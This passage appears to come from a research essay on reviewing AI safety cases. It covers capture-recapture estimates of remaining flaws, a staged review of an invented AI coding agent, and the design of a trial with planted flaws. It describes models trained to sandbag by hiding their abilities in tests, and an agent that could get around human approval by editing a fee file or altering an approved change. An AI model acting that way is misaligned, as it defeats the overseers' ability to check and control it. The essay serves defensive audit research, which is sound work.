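A team that keeps every finding must then decide which ones to believe. The combined scores assume that somebody can pick out the correct diagnoses, which is much harder without an answer key. Auditors gave a confidence level for 259 guesses about dishonest experiments, 64 of which matched a planted flaw. The auditors also had trouble choosing from other people's findings. Most of them received two reports by an AI model, which together would have scored about 33%, but their own reports averaged 22%. The two AI reports had the advantage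 of containing ten guesses in total, but a single AI report still averaged about 24%.

Reviewers with different strengths can find different flaws. The model GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no human had noticed, and humans fully identified one that no model had. But variety doesn't make up for weak reviewers. On major flaws, a person and Claude Fable 5.1 together scored 52.0%, better than two people (37.9%) but worse than two reports by Fable 5.1 (55.9%). Giving reviewers different focuses could also add variety while making each reviewer weaker. In the requirements experiments it worked because students given a scenario didn't become worse at finding faults outside it.

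### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap between separate searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. The warfarin researchers used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of risks in their clinic.

If the first reviewer finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear in both reports, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

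If one reviewer finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

Now suppose that both reviewers use the same list, and it leads them to more of the same flaws:

| | 6 in common | 8 in common |
|---|---|---|
| Different flaws found | 16 | 14 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 15 |
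| Estimated number remaining | 4 | 1 |

The second pair has found fewer flaws, but its review looks more complete. A manager who used the estimate to decide when to stop would stop the worse review sooner.

This can happen even if the reviewers never speak to each other. For example, a safety case might have ten listed flaws, each of which a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and ten unlisted flaws with a 20% chance each. On average, two reviewers would each find ten flaws, with 6.8 in common. The formula would give a total of about 15, which implies that one or two remain unfound. Almost seven would actually remain, nearly all of them unlisted.

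Estimating the total separately for listed and unlisted flaws would fix this in principle, since each estimate would be ten. But two reviewers who each find about two of the ten unlisted flaws will have found none of the same ones about two times out of three. The formula then divides by zero and gives no estimate.

Software researchers have tried more elaborate versions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four basic models, which differ in whether they let some flaws be easier to find than others and whether they let some reviewers be better than others. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended a model that lets flaws differ. It uses a technique called the jackknife, which treats flaws found by only one person as a sign that more are hidden.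 In its simplest form, with *k* reviewers, the estimate is

flaws found + (*k* − 1) / *k* × flaws found by exactly one reviewer

For the case with ten listed and ten unlisted flaws, this gives about 16 with two reviewers and 19 with four, when the true total is 20. The method helps, but it needs several reviewers. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) also gives four as the minimum and calls the number of inspectors the method's main problem.

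Adding reviewers doesn't solve every problem with capture-recapture. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They proposed a correction based on experience from earlier inspections, which an organisation reviewing a new technology may not have. Even the best model occasionally produces wildly wrong estimates, according to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*.

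The most serious limitation is that the jackknife estimate is too low when hardly anyone can see the flaws. If each reviewer's chance of finding an unlisted flaw were 5% instead of 20%, four reviewers would get an estimate of about 13 rather than 20. The dishonest experiment with the slow training is a real example. Of its six planted flaws, all five auditors noticed one, one auditor partly noticed another, and nobody noticed the other four. The jackknife gives 2 + 4/5 × 1, or about three flaws instead of six. This is a harsh test, because the flaws were hidden on purpose.

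Capture–recapture is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If separate reviewers find mostly different flaws, many probably remain, whereas agreement could mean that few remain or that everyone looked in the same places. Teams should base the estimate on notes made before anyone opens the checklist, so that the checklist can't increase the overlap between reviewers' findings.

### One claim reviewed in stages

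An invented example shows how these procedures could fit together. A company uses an AI agent to write software and claims in its safety case that "the agent cannot change the live payment system unless a person approves the change." The company argues that the agent can only propose changes and that the release tool rejects any unapproved change. As evidence, it reports 500 test tasks in which no unapproved change reached the live system.

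The reviewer's list has six entries:

- an undefined term in the claim
- tests that differ from real use
- too few tests
- errors in scoring
- evidence from an older version of the model
- a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test

The reviewer first reads the case without the checklist, then imagines that thousands of customers have been charged twice after a change that nobody approved, and tries to explain how this happened. The reviewer uses the checklist only after these steps.

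| Stage | Doubt recorded | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Free search | Each approver gets 80 requests a day and may approve them without reading | No |
| Free search | The payment system reads its fees from a file that the agent can edit without a release | No |
| Free search | The tests ran on a copy of the system that no other agents were using | Yes |
| Imagined failure | The agent can alter a change after approval but before release | No |
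| List | "A person" is undefined, and another AI agent has an approver's account | Yes |
| List | The tests used last month's model | Yes |
| List | 500 tests are too few to rule out rare failures | Yes |

The fee file is the most damaging discovery because it makes the claim false no matter how well the release tool works. A reviewer who started with the checklist might have addressed the item "tests that differ from real use" by pointing to the copied system, then moved on without asking what else the agent can edit.

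Going through the list is still worthwhile. A reviewer absorbed in how payments work could easily forget a dull task like checking the model's version. The entry about too few tests also reminds the reviewer to calculate how high the failure rate could be. When 500 independent tests produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 / 500, or 0.6%. If the agent proposes 2,000 changes a week, a rate at that limit would mean about 12 failures a week.

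The division into stages is invented, and a real reviewer might notice all seven doubts in one reading or miss the fee file altogether. Either way, if the reviewer records when each doubt arose and closes it only with a written reason, nobody can quietly drop an unlisted doubt because the form has no box for it.

### Revising the list after a surprise

The company could now add an entry for changes that somebody alters after approval. A broader wording, such as "anything that can change between a check and the action it permits", would help with other systems too. CWE already lists this kind of software gap as CWE-367, so the failure was known even though it wasn't on this reviewer's list.

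Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers plan for such revisions. A safety case should state which events require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capabilities or a wider deployment. Developers should also add near misses and odd behaviour to their hazard log. DeepMind's case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but it had no measurable criteria for when it would stop being valid.

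Each new checklist entry leaves reviewers a little less time to search for unlisted failures, so a team should find out why its review missed a failure before adding it to the checklist. A new entry won't help much if someone had already raised the failure and a colleague had talked them out of it.

How much reviewers learn from being surprised is also uncertain. After every audit, Shenoy and colleagues told the auditor which flaws were present. All the flaws came from the same saboteur, so auditors could have learned that person's habits, but their later audits were no better than their earlier ones. Few auditors completed many audits, though, so an improvement could have gone undetected.

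### A trial that would measure displacement

A direct test would compare three groups of reviewers on safety cases with planted flaws. The first group would have no checklist, the second would have one from the start, and the third would search freely before receiving one. All three would get the same total time, because otherwise the third group could do better by working longer.

The researchers could write four short safety cases with three flaws in each, and make two versions of the checklist, one naming six of the 12 flaws and the other naming the remaining six. Every flaw would then be listed for some reviewers and unlisted for others, as in the Berlin experiment with medical students, so the result wouldn't depend on whether the unlisted flaws were harder to find.

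Suppose that reviewers find 50% of unlisted flaws without a list, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 40%. The usual formula for the number of observations in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is about 385 judgments per group, or 65 reviewers per group if each judges six unlisted flaws.

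This assumes that one reviewer's six results are independent, but a good reviewer will tend to find several flaws and a poor one few. To allow for this clustering, we multiply by 1 + 5*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same reviewer:

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Observations per group | Reviewers per group | Reviewers in all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 385 | 65 | 195 |
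| 0.1 | 578 | 97 | 291 |
| 0.2 | 770 | 129 | 387 |

The difficulty of the flaws matters just as much. In one audit of the dishonest experiments, the score was roughly 22%. If reviewers found only that share of the planted flaws, detecting a fall of one-fifth, to 17.6%, would take about 1,280 observations per group. Researchers could save money by planting flaws that about half of reviewers find, but those flaws would be less like the novel risks that people worry about most.

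Blind audits of AI models have already solved some of the practical problems of testing checklists. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had teams of people look for a hidden objective in a language model, and three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The organisers knew the objective and the auditors didn't, as a trial of checklists would require.

A later audit shows why the trial must also count false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five models. Two had been trained to hide their abilities in tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two of the five right. A trial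 that counted only the flaws people found would reward reviewers who object to everything, so some of the safety cases should contain no planted flaws.

Reviewers in the trial should also report how many flaws they think remain. A fourth group that used the list first and then searched freely would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the free search itself. This group would require at least 65 more reviewers.

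The three-group trial would be large by the standards of the field. It needs at least 1,155 opportunities to find a flaw, while the 25 auditors of the dishonest experiments together had 155. Researchers could start with language models as reviewers to help choose flaws of suitable difficulty before recruiting people, although they would still learn little about other flaws from hundreds of runs on the same 12.
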